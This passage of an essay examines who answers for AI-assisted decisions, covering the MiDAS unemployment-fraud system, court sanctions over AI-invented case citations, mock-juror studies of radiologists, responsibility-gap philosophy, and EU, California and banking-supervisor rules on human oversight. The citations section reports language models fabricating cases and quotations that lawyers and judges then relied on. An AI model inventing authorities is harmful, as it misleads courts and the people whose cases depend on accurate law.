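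Administrative law judges, who hear appeals against the agency's decisions, were the first to notice the problem. Government Technology reports that by the spring and early summer of 2014, claimants were showing them records that disproved the allegations. The claimants had already sent these records to the agency, but MiDAS had not taken them into account, and some data had been corrupted or lost in the move from the old computer system. In July 2014 one judge, Nancy Bondar, dismissed an allegation and wrote that the notice had been issued in error because of MiDAS.

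Each judge could correct only the case in front of them. People who did not appeal, perhaps because the notice had gone to an old address, did not benefit from Bondar's ruling. The agency did not promise to have employees double-check the system's findings until the autumn of 2015, more than a year later. Appeals can therefore work well for the people who use them and still leave the underlying fault in place, unless someone counts the reversals and has the power to shut the system down.

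The state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action over the accusations. As in Australia, most of the money came from the public, including the people the agency had falsely accused.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who rely on AI have much less excuse than Vasquez. Language models sometimes invent court cases with plausible names and quotations, but a lawyer can check in a few minutes whether a case exists. In the first well-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 fine over a filing that cited cases invented by ChatGPT.

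The penalties have since become more varied, partly because several people usually had a chance to catch the error. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming penalized three people for a filing against Walmart in which eight of the nine cited cases did not exist. He fined the lawyer who drafted it $3,000 and removed him from the case. He fined two colleagues $1,000 each for letting their names go on the document without checking it.

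In a California case that year, *Lacey v. State Farm*, such errors nearly influenced a decision. Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of the case, found the authorities in a brief persuasive, looked them up, and discovered that some did not exist. He ordered the two law firms involved to pay about $31,000 but did not penalise any individual lawyer. That seems sensible where several people missed the error, since a firm, unlike a single associate, can change its procedures.

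Opposing lawyers can also miss fabricated quotations. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated. It refused to award legal fees to the other side, partly because that side had not spotted the fabrications either. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief with invented quotations, and suggested that it would have been more lenient if she had been more candid.

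Judges have made the same mistake, with milder consequences than the fines lawyers risk. In 2025 a Georgia appeal court threw out a divorce order because the trial judge had relied on cases that did not exist. The court fined the husband's lawyer, who appeared to have drafted the order. Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told the chairman of a Senate committee that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity in the other. Both judges said they had tightened their procedures.

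None of these penalties fell on the companies whose software had generated the fake cases. Sparing the company is easier to defend here than in Uber's case, because the lawyers chose the tool, could check its output and signed the result. Elish's term does not fit someone who had full control and didn't use it, but it fits better when a partner tells a junior lawyer to produce twice as many briefs with AI and leaves no time for checking.

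### What mock jurors think of doctors

Few lawsuits over medical AI have reached a jury, so researchers describe invented cases to members of the public and ask who was at fault. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In each story, an AI advised a doctor to give either standard or non-standard care, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

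When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors gained no similar benefit from rejecting the advice and giving standard care. Tobia and colleagues conclude that liability law is unlikely to discourage doctors from using AI and may even encourage it.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 participants to read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and to decide whether the radiologist had failed in their duty to the patient. For each missed diagnosis, the accounts differed only in the AI's role.

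| What the AI did | Blamed the radiologist: brain bleed | Blamed the radiologist: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When the radiologist overrode a correct AI alert, the share of people who blamed the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when no AI was used. When the AI missed the abnormality too, the share was only 6 and 2 points lower than with no AI, and those differences could be due to chance.

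Participants tended to judge the radiologist less severely if they learned how often the software made mistakes. This makes sense, because dismissing an alert looks less careless once jurors know how many of the other alerts were false.

These studies measure first impressions. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, argue with one another and are told what the law requires, any of which could change the result. Most malpractice claims also end without a trial. But lawyers settle claims partly by guessing what a jury would do, and doctors may act on their fears whether or not those fears are accurate.

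### How liability can produce over-reliance

Suppose an AI flags a brain scan on which the radiologist sees nothing. She can order a further test or dismiss the alert. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she should order the test when

*q* × *m* > (1 − *q*) × *f*

where *q* is the chance that the alert is right, *m* is the chance of blame for a missed bleed and *f* is the chance of blame for a needless test. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure *f*, so suppose it is 15%. With *m* at 56.3%, their figure for a miss without AI, she should order the test if she thinks there is at least a 21% chance of a bleed. With *m* at 72.9%, the threshold falls to 17%. The alert should also change her estimate of *q*, but this fall comes on top of that and has nothing to do with the patient. It comes entirely from the fact that there is now a record of the alert.

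Even a shift of four points could matter, because it would apply to every alert. A radiologist worried about blame has a reason to accept the AI's alerts but little reason to rely on it when it flags nothing, since half the participants still blamed the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed. Liability should therefore lead to more needless tests. It does less to explain why readers in Yan Chen's pilot study missed more cancers when the software left them unmarked.

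Tobia and colleagues' results suggest that doctors have a similar incentive to accept the AI's advice in treatment decisions, at least when it recommends the usual treatment. Hospitals keep doctors in charge so that they can override the AI when it is wrong, but the two studies together suggest that a jury may blame doctors most for an override that turns out badly.

This doesn't necessarily make patients worse off. If doctors reject too much good advice, as the Kenyan clinical officers seem to have done, some fear of blame could improve their decisions. But it would push them just as strongly to follow bad advice. A hospital could reduce the distortion by telling courts how often its software raises false alarms and by recording doctors' reasons for dismissing alerts, though busy doctors might find it quicker to order the test than to give a reason for skipping it.

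### What the public accepts

People's answers to surveys about AI in medicine depend on the question. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults how they would feel if their own health care provider "relied on artificial intelligence to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments". Sixty percent said they would be uncomfortable and 39% comfortable. But in the same survey, 65% said they would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening.

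The first question does not specify whether a doctor would check the AI's diagnosis, and respondents may have read "relied on" to mean that nobody would. The second describes a narrow task with an obvious benefit. People may also find it easier to imagine software examining a photograph of a mole than choosing their treatment. The survey took place weeks after ChatGPT's release, so opinion may have shifted since.

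In 2018, Pew asked 4,594 American adults about automated risk scores for people being considered for parole. Fifty-six percent found them unacceptable and 42% found them acceptable. The question was about a program that scores people, and many of those who objected might have objected even more to one that made the decision.

In experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that participants rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than the same proceedings before a human. The gap narrowed when the AI gave the parties a hearing and reasons they could understand. Participants' preference for human judges seemed to depend more on doubts about whether an AI would be accurate and thorough than on a wish to be heard by a person. If so, it may weaken as the systems improve. Robodebt's victims had no hearing, and their debt notices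 did not show how the system had calculated what they owed.

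## Arguments for and against keeping final responsibility with people

After Robodebt, many people would want a person to make every decision that could do as much harm as it did. Defenders of that rule give very different reasons, including blame, the authority of public office, justice to the individual and safety. Some of their arguments support having a person decide each case, but others support only the much less demanding requirement that a person answer for what the machine does.

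### Someone to answer for the harm

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that we can fairly blame people only for what they could control. We blame the owner if a candle burns down a house, because the owner knew how candles behave, but we blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes. A machine that learns can leave us with nobody to blame. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after leaving the factory.

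His medical example is software that researchers built to look for lung cancer cells in biopsy images when no senior pathologist is available. They designed it to avoid missing cancers, so it sometimes gives healthy people a false diagnosis. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for this, as long as users know the machine's limits, because the programmer chose the less dangerous kind of error. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would make the software pointless, since it is meant for clinics without one.

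Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, treats the gap in responsibility as a reason not to use such machines, at least in war. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers did not choose the target, and neither did the officer who sent it out. Punishing the aircraft would mean nothing unless it could suffer in a way we took seriously, so that we would feel we had done it a serious wrong if we found we had punished the wrong robot. Sparrow believes we owe it to the dead and their relatives to ensure that someone can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that using the aircraft would be unethical.

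Away from the battlefield, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. When a decision can ruin someone's life, there should be a person whom others can question about it, and can punish or dismiss for making it badly.
2. Nobody can do this to an AI. It can produce an explanation, but it loses nothing if the explanation is false.
3. If an AI makes the decision, its developers and users have too little control over that particular case to deserve the blame.
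4. So a person should make the decision.

Giving a person the final say closes the responsibility gap fairly only if that person could have reached an independent judgement. Sparrow himself points out that the problem returns when a person has the last word but relies on AI to decide, like a fighter pilot whose computer labels other aircraft as friend or foe. A radiologist who clears a woman partly because software gave her a low score is in a similar position. Leaving the final say with a person guarantees that there is someone to blame, which is how moral crumple zones arise.

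### Whether there is a gap at all

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm back to people, they are responsible. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to look for someone to blame. We already accept this when lightning starts a fire. But nobody chooses lightning, whereas hospitals choose to use AI, sometimes to save on radiologists. When an institution chooses to expose people to a risk, they have a reasonable complaint if nobody will explain the result to them, even if nobody deserves punishment.

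Peter Königs argued in 2022 that responsibility gaps may exist but need not worry us. According to his critic Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Königs reasons that gaps can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. If a developer skimped on testing, we can still blame the developer, so companies still have a reason to be careful.

Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. This argument is weak because defining a gap as bad doesn't show that anyone is worse off. His argument about evidence is stronger. We usually infer that a manufacturer was negligent when its product malfunctions and hurts someone, but we can't make that inference if nothing links the machine's behaviour to what the manufacturer did.

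However, Champagne is writing about machines with something like free will, which he says nobody has built yet. Risk scores and image readers have nothing like free will. Uber's managers and Robodebt's officials had plenty of control over what went wrong. Da Silva (2024) points out that philosophers also claim to find responsibility gaps in governments and companies. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes separating gaps in knowledge from misaligned control. Robodebt looks more like a gap in knowledge, since it took a royal commission to establish who had known what.

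### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good because they can spare people tragic choices, in which meeting one obligation means failing another. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, faces such a choice. She may feel guilty whatever she does, and others may blame her even though there was no right answer. If she passed the decision to a colleague, the colleague would bear the burden instead. A machine would feel nothing, so giving it the decision could spare them both, but only if nobody blames the doctor for using it.

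One objection is that she could toss a coin. Danaher agrees that chance suits cases where the claims are equal, but considers it a poor way to divide money among different hospitals and treatments. A harder objection, from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, is that managers who let a machine divide the money have still chosen how to divide it, so they remain responsible for the result. Danaher answers with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute over a field. Their decision to use an arbitrator may be beyond criticism even if the ruling is open to criticism.

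The comparison supports Danaher's argument less than he thinks. The farmers can ask the arbitrator to explain the ruling, but Danaher would sometimes prefer a machine whose trade-offs nobody can see, because visible trade-offs return the burden to people.

He would allow delegation only when the choice is really tragic and the system is reliable, and he says people should openly discuss the decision to delegate before they make it. He suggests insurance funds to compensate anyone harmed. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, he is more concerned with moral responsibility than legal liability. Even with those limits, institutions have an interest in calling a choice tragic. A shortage of hospital beds often results from earlier budgets, and an official who never has to decide which patient goes without a bed has less reason to pay for more of them.

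None of these replies removes the need for someone to explain a decision that has badly harmed a particular person. But the person who explains it need not be the one who made it, so answerability is not a sufficient reason for a doctor or judge to decide every case. It is an even weaker reason for people to produce the forecasts and summaries that someone else will weigh before acting.

### The authority of an office

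Judges and central bankers have power because a law gives it to whoever holds their office. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens describes the accountability they owe in return to a forum such as a parliament. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when it is acceptable to give unelected officials so much power. His conditions include that elected politicians set a clear goal and can monitor progress towards it, and that officials leave the big choices about society's values and who gets what to those politicians.

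On this view, a builder ruined by a rise in interest rates can at least trace the decision through the committee to Congress and the voters. If a model set the rate, the builder could trace it only to a technical team that no voter had authorised. The builder could fairly object to this even if the model set better rates than the committee, because setting rates well does not give anyone the authority to set them.

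But office-holders already depend on models they couldn't explain. Few members of a rate-setting committee could reconstruct the forecasts in front of them. They can still say why they trusted one estimate more than another and what they decided as a result, especially if the bank keeps the kind of record Mustacchi proposes. This defence works only while they have reasons of their own. If they adopt whatever rate a model recommends and a language model drafts their statement, Congress will question twelve people about an argument none of them made.

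Legitimacy doesn't always require a person to decide each case. Since 1975, US Social Security benefits have risen automatically with consumer prices. No official decides how much each pensioner's benefit should rise, and hardly anyone thinks this illegitimate, because Congress passed the formula, anyone can check it and Congress can repeal it. It is less clear that a legislature can legitimately hand a decision to a neural network, since legislators wouldn't know what they had voted for.

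The argument therefore applies most strongly when the state uses discretion to jail someone, remove a child or set an interest rate. It applies much less to a private clinic, whose patients can agree to let software read an X-ray or go elsewhere.

### Choosing between kinds of fairness

Some decisions require a choice between values. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program used in American courts to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. As Danaher recounts, the dispute that followed showed that a program can't satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once. Invented figures for two groups of defendants show why:

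| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk and would reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Labelled high-risk but would not reoffend | 20 | 8 |

The program looks fair by two standards. In both groups, 60% of those it labels high-risk would reoffend, and it identifies 60% of those who would. But it wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend (40%), and only 8 of the 80 in group B (10%). To make those two error rates equal, the court would have to give up equality on at least one of the other measures. More data cannot settle which kind of fairness matters most, or how many needless detentions the court should accept to prevent one crime. A central bank faces a similar choice when it decides how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation.

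People should make that choice, and in a democracy voters should be able to remove them. They don't have to make it separately for each defendant, because a legislature could choose the standard once and let a formula apply it. This might be more open than leaving the choice to judges, who make the same trade-off without stating it. Danaher acknowledges this advantage of algorithms, but he prefers to keep trade-offs hidden in tragic cases. In public decisions, hiding them conflicts with the duty to give reasons.

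### Judging one person's case

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends individual justice, the idea that each case needs assessing on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. A legislature can't settle this in advance, and Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) describes the same ideal as treating people as unique individuals. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that predictive algorithms in court are incompatible with this ideal because they assess people by patterns in a population.

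Suppose two young men with identical records have each stolen a phone. One sold it to pay for a funeral, and the other took it on a dare. A formula that uses only their records must give them the same score. Adding more facts wouldn't meet Binns's standard, because the formula would still compare each man with others who resembled him. This objection goes further than Meehl's broken-leg example, in which knowing about the leg makes a prediction more accurate. The funeral may matter to what the man deserves even if it doesn't affect his chance of reoffending.

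But human judges generalise too. The weaker judges studied by Angelova and colleagues, for example, gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. Judges also disagree with one another about the same person. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. They describe a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by nearly four years on average. The judges all had the same facts, so closer attention to the defendant's life cannot explain the difference. A defendant might reasonably prefer a formula to a sentence that depends on which judge hears the case.

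In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), Sunstein argues that algorithms eliminate noise and can reduce bias, though he accepts that they may also reproduce discrimination in their data. The case for consistency needs some care, because errors come from two sources:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

A consistent model can be less accurate than inconsistent economists. If a model always forecasts inflation exactly one point too low, it has no noise, but its mean squared error is 1. Economists whose forecasts are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points have a mean squared error of 0.64. Averaging four independent forecasts would halve the economists' noise without any AI, which is one reason to give decisions to committees. Sunstein's claim is true of a fixed formula but not of every AI system, because a language model can answer the same question differently each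 time.

In sentencing, some disagreement between judges also reflects different views of what punishment is for. Noise is still a serious objection there, because the length of a sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. Guidelines that judges could depart from only with written reasons would address much of that objection without removing the judge.

Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction has precisely defined such a right. He would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. That would protect someone whose score was wrong, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted a judge to hear about his personal circumstances, such as a funeral.

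Individual justice is a good reason for a person to decide a criminal sentence or the custody of a child, because these decisions depend on what someone deserves or needs. The argument is poor for judging whether an X-ray shows cancer, where the patient mainly wants the right answer, and it doesn't apply to setting an interest rate, which involves no individual case.

### Stopping a bad system

Copies of a model share its faults. Suppose each of 1,000 judges has a 1% chance of developing a seriously harmful habit in a given year. About ten will develop one, and people can appeal to the others. If a single model with the same 1% chance makes the decisions in all 1,000 courts, no court will be affected in most years, but about once a century all of them will be. The average number of affected courts is the same, but the second arrangement is more dangerous because it can leave no court whose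 sound decisions can be compared with the bad ones.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that two employers who rank applicants with the same algorithm can make worse hires overall than if each used its own judgement, even when the algorithm is more accurate than either employer. This can happen because both employers make the same mistakes.

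People who keep making decisions can notice such errors and take over if the model has to be withdrawn. A society that stops making these decisions may lose that ability. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose their skills, and Danaher adds that people who delegate too many hard moral choices may become worse at making them. Society can also lose skilled staff. If a programme cut its radiologists by 44%, in line with the fall in reading workload in the Swedish trial, it would need 79% more reading capacity to go back to two radiologists for every image, and radiologists take years to train.

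But a reviewer gives no protection against model errors they can't detect, and Yan Chen's pilot study suggests this happens with cancers that the software misses. Matthias argues that supervision can be impossible because the machine has information its supervisor lacks or works too fast. Sparrow adds that competition can lead armies to remove the supervisor, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. A central bank doesn't face this pressure because it has weeks between meetings.

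A shared model also has an advantage over 1,000 judges, since one correction repairs every copy. The safety argument is strongest as a case for whatever would get the fault noticed and corrected, which doesn't have to be a person reviewing every case. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year and has radiologists read a random 5% of the mammograms without seeing the AI's results. At five cancers per 1,000 women, they would find about 25. If the software normally flags 21 or 22 of these but flags only 15 after a faulty update, the drop should be visible by the end of the year. A month's sample would include only about two cancers, too few to reveal a drop, so serious faults would need a faster check as well. Reading the sample would also give radiologists practice without AI.

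This argument about shared failure matters most for a system that makes thousands of decisions in many places. A country has only one interest rate, so a bad decision affects everyone whether a person or a model makes it. Shared failure would become a concern if many central banks relied on the same model and misread the same shock.

### Who pays for the human decision

If people with the final say are less accurate than the AI, their extra errors harm others. In the knee MRI study, radiologists with the final say gave about three more wrong answers per 100 readings than the AI did alone. The public gets a doctor it can question, but patients whose scans were misread may never learn that the software had the right answer. In bail decisions, a judge who wrongly overrides the software can keep someone in jail who would have come back to court, or release someone who goes on to hurt a stranger.

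Anyone who defends a human final decision for the sake of accountability should say how many extra errors that accountability is worth. In a clinic that makes 10,000 diagnoses a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 100 more wrong diagnoses. Most patients probably would not accept this just to have somebody to blame. But a defendant facing prison could reasonably give up some accuracy for a hearing before a judge who can show mercy.

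Sometimes the person makes the decisions more accurate than the AI would alone, as the judge in Wisconsin and the colorectal endoscopists seem to have done. But human control can start to reduce accuracy as the AI improves, and an institution that never tests the AI alone won't notice. For interest rates, nobody can calculate how much accuracy is lost, which makes human control easier to defend but does not show that there is no loss.

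Accuracy can also be the wrong measure, as it may have been when Virginia's judges were lenient with young offenders. Patients whose cancer was missed have a clearer grievance, because nobody wanted that result.

### Answering for the system

People could answer for a system without deciding each case, which would satisfy most of the argument for answerability and much of the argument for safety. They would have to defend the choice of system, the limits on its use and how staff used it. Drug regulation already works this way. A regulator can't predict which patient will have a rare reaction to a drug it approves, but it answers for whether the trials were good enough, whether doctors received clear warnings and how quickly it acted on reports of harm.

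Matthias objects that knowing 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't tell us who is responsible when one fails. That is true if we want someone to blame for the single failure, but the people who installed the lifts could know the failure rate, and they can answer for having accepted it. Sparrow similarly concedes that if a manufacturer has disclosed a weapon's limits, those who send it into battle assume the responsibility.

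In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a sufficiently senior person agrees in advance to answer for whatever autonomous robots do. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* discusses whether someone can take responsibility simply by declaring it. Volunteering doesn't make someone guilty of an error they couldn't have foreseen, so punishing them as if they were guilty would be unfair. But volunteering does give injured people someone to question. If the volunteer can also suspend the system, and will lose their job for ignoring warnings, the promise gives them a strong reason to look for faults.

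Robodebt shows how naming a responsible executive can fail. The people formally responsible for the scheme had the power to stop it, and most of them lost little when it collapsed. Naming an executive works only if an outside body can find out what that person knew and impose a serious penalty.

An executive who answers for 50,000 decisions also can't explain an individual decision to the person it harmed. People therefore need to be able to appeal to someone with the time and authority to reopen their case. As MiDAS showed, someone else must count the successful appeals.

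The balance between governing a system and deciding individual cases could differ from one field to another. This is one possible division:

| Decision | What people settle in advance | What AI could decide alone | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening mammograms | How many false alarms to accept for each cancer found, and when to suspend the software | Clearing low-risk images, if trials support it | Doubtful images and a random sample read without AI |
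| Release before trial | Which risks count, the cut-off and the standard of fairness | Releasing people below the cut-off | Every detention, after a hearing |
| Interest rates | The central bank's goals | Nothing | Every change, and every decision not to change |

In the bail row, the software can release people but never jail them, so a defendant always gets a hearing before losing their freedom. This rule protects defendants better than it protects people harmed by someone released in error, and a legislature might reasonably choose a different rule.

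The middle position has few advantages for setting interest rates. Letting a model decide would save almost no labour, and nobody could build a record showing that it set rates well. Unless Congress fixed the weight given to unemployment by law, whoever configured the model would be making the kind of value judgement that Tucker wants unelected officials to avoid. The committee's members also make this judgement when they vote, but Congress knows who they are and can call them to defend it.

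## What laws and supervisors require of the human decision-maker

Most laws on AI in decision-making cover individual decisions and require a person to take some part in them. The European Union's data protection law lets people object to certain decisions that no person made, and its AI Act will require developers to build systems that people can supervise. California reserves some decisions for people. Few laws yet make an executive answer for an AI system in the way a drug regulator answers for a medicine, but financial supervisors hold the institution responsible for the result, whether or not anyone reviewed it.

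### Decisions made solely by a machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is the standard example. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law allows it. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to have someone at the company intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

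A bank could try to avoid these rules by placing a clerk at the end of the process. Europe's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines they revised in 2018, which say that a token gesture does not count as human involvement and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. An Amsterdam appeal court reasoned similarly in a 2023 case against Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications they had.

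In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some companies that only supply a score. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it cited trade secrecy and described its method only in general terms. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. If Article 22 had covered only the lender's decision, the applicant could have sought an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

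The judges set no threshold for "strongly", and a lender's records may not show how much its officers rely on the score. A loan officer who agrees with the score in 95% of cases may be copying it, or may have read the same file and reached the same answer. The Wisconsin bail judge agreed with the formula nearly as often when its recommendation was hidden as when it was visible, so most of that agreement did not come from relying on it. To tell the two apart, a lender would have to record each officer's provisional decision before showing them the score.

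Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies automate contract decisions even where a person could have made them.

### Systems that people can oversee

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include software for hiring, scoring people's credit, deciding who gets public benefits and helping judges to research facts and law, but not software for setting interest rates.

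Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the article's term for the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

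The evidence so far suggests that being aware of the risk does little to prevent mistakes. Doctors who had taken a course in using language models still did worse when the model's advice contained planted errors, and no experiment has shown that a warning would have helped them.

The Act is stricter about one use, software that identifies people from their face or another physical feature. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. It is important that they check separately, as it is for the two radiologists in German breast screening, but they both start from the same suggested match, whereas the radiologists start from an unmarked image.

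Article 26 requires the deployer, meaning the hospital, bank or agency that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if a serious risk appears, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. These logs of what the system did need not include the reviewer's reasons for agreeing with it, which Mustacchi would want a central bank to write down.

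None of these duties applies yet. The first were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law known as the Omnibus came into force and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need a safety assessment, including many medical devices.

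### California's reserved decisions

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may make that decision, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

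Requiring a licensed decision-maker does not ensure that this person reads the file. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after a computer flagged treatments that did not match the diagnosis. Cigna disputed the account. SB 1120 would forbid medical denials made this way, even though a doctor nominally made each one, because no one can consider a patient's history in a second. To enforce the law, a regulator would first have to obtain records showing how long the doctor took.

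For workers, California has chosen a weaker rule. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first attempt in 2025, as Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) recounts, but signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. The law applies from 1 July 2027. Its supporters promoted it as the first of its kind in the United States, according to the California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

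The final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars an employer from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the decision, and must tell the employee in writing that it did so. The employer may not use output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The reviewer needs no qualifications, though, and may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse worker gets a low productivity score because her scanner kept failing. A reviewer who checks the scanner's log will find few scans and confirm the score. The log would show if the software had miscalculated, much as Allegheny's call workers could spot a miscalculated score in the family's records. But the reviewer would have to talk to someone to learn that the scanner was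 broken, which the law permits but does not require.

"Primarily" is not defined either, so employers could call every score a minor factor. The legislature partly guarded against this. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system in such a decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

Enforcement is limited. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an earlier draft would have let workers sue for damages themselves, but the final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. It also drops workers' right to a copy of their last 12 months of data and lets them request only a description of it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour, skipping it saves $120, so the penalty alone deters only employers who expect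 to be caught at least 24% of the time. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, which may matter more.

### When the bank answers for the model

Sanjay Malhotra, governor of the Reserve Bank of India, stated the financial supervisors' approach most clearly in *Winning in the AI Era* (2026), a speech to bankers in Mumbai that August. He told them that a bank may not put the blame for a decision on its model, whether it is customers, auditors or the Reserve Bank itself asking for the explanation. According to ETV Bharat's *RBI Guv Asks Banks To Build Meaningful Human Oversight* (2026), he added in the speech as delivered that a bank cannot blame its supplier either.

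A bank can satisfy this principle without having anyone look at each loan. What it can't do is disown the loans that go wrong. Malhotra therefore asked for things that an institution has to organise in advance:

- a list of every AI system in use, including those inside suppliers' products
- rules approved by the board that make someone accountable for outcomes
- contracts that let the bank audit a supplier's model, get an explanation of it and replace it

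He still wants human oversight wherever an error could seriously harm a customer or the financial system, by which he means the ability to explain, intervene and override. These are expectations he set out in a speech, and the Reserve Bank's guidelines on model risk were still a draft.

Gabriel Makhlouf, governor of the Central Bank of Ireland, said at a book launch on 8 October that directors need to know enough to judge where AI may fall short and should be ready to challenge management, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Governor Urges Clear Accountability as Banks Weigh AI* (2026). He also thinks clearly defined individual roles help people to accept responsibility and raise concerns. He announced no new policy, but Ireland already has rules that define individual responsibilities. So does Britain, where senior bankers have had written responsibilities since 2016. If a bank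 breaks the rules in an area one of them is responsible for, the regulator can penalise that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consider human review of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They reportedly want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process instead. Firms had been telling the Bank much the same since at least February, according to *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026). An earlier version of Alexander's article named Iosco, the body for securities regulators, instead of the FSB.

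In *Agents of change* (June 2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent "is unlikely to be realistic". She was referring to software that trades or pays bills by itself. If an agent places ten orders a second, no one can approve each order. She suggested looking at market-wide controls, such as a switch that stops trading if faulty models cause a crash. She also said that better governance and accountability may be needed, but did not say what that would look like.

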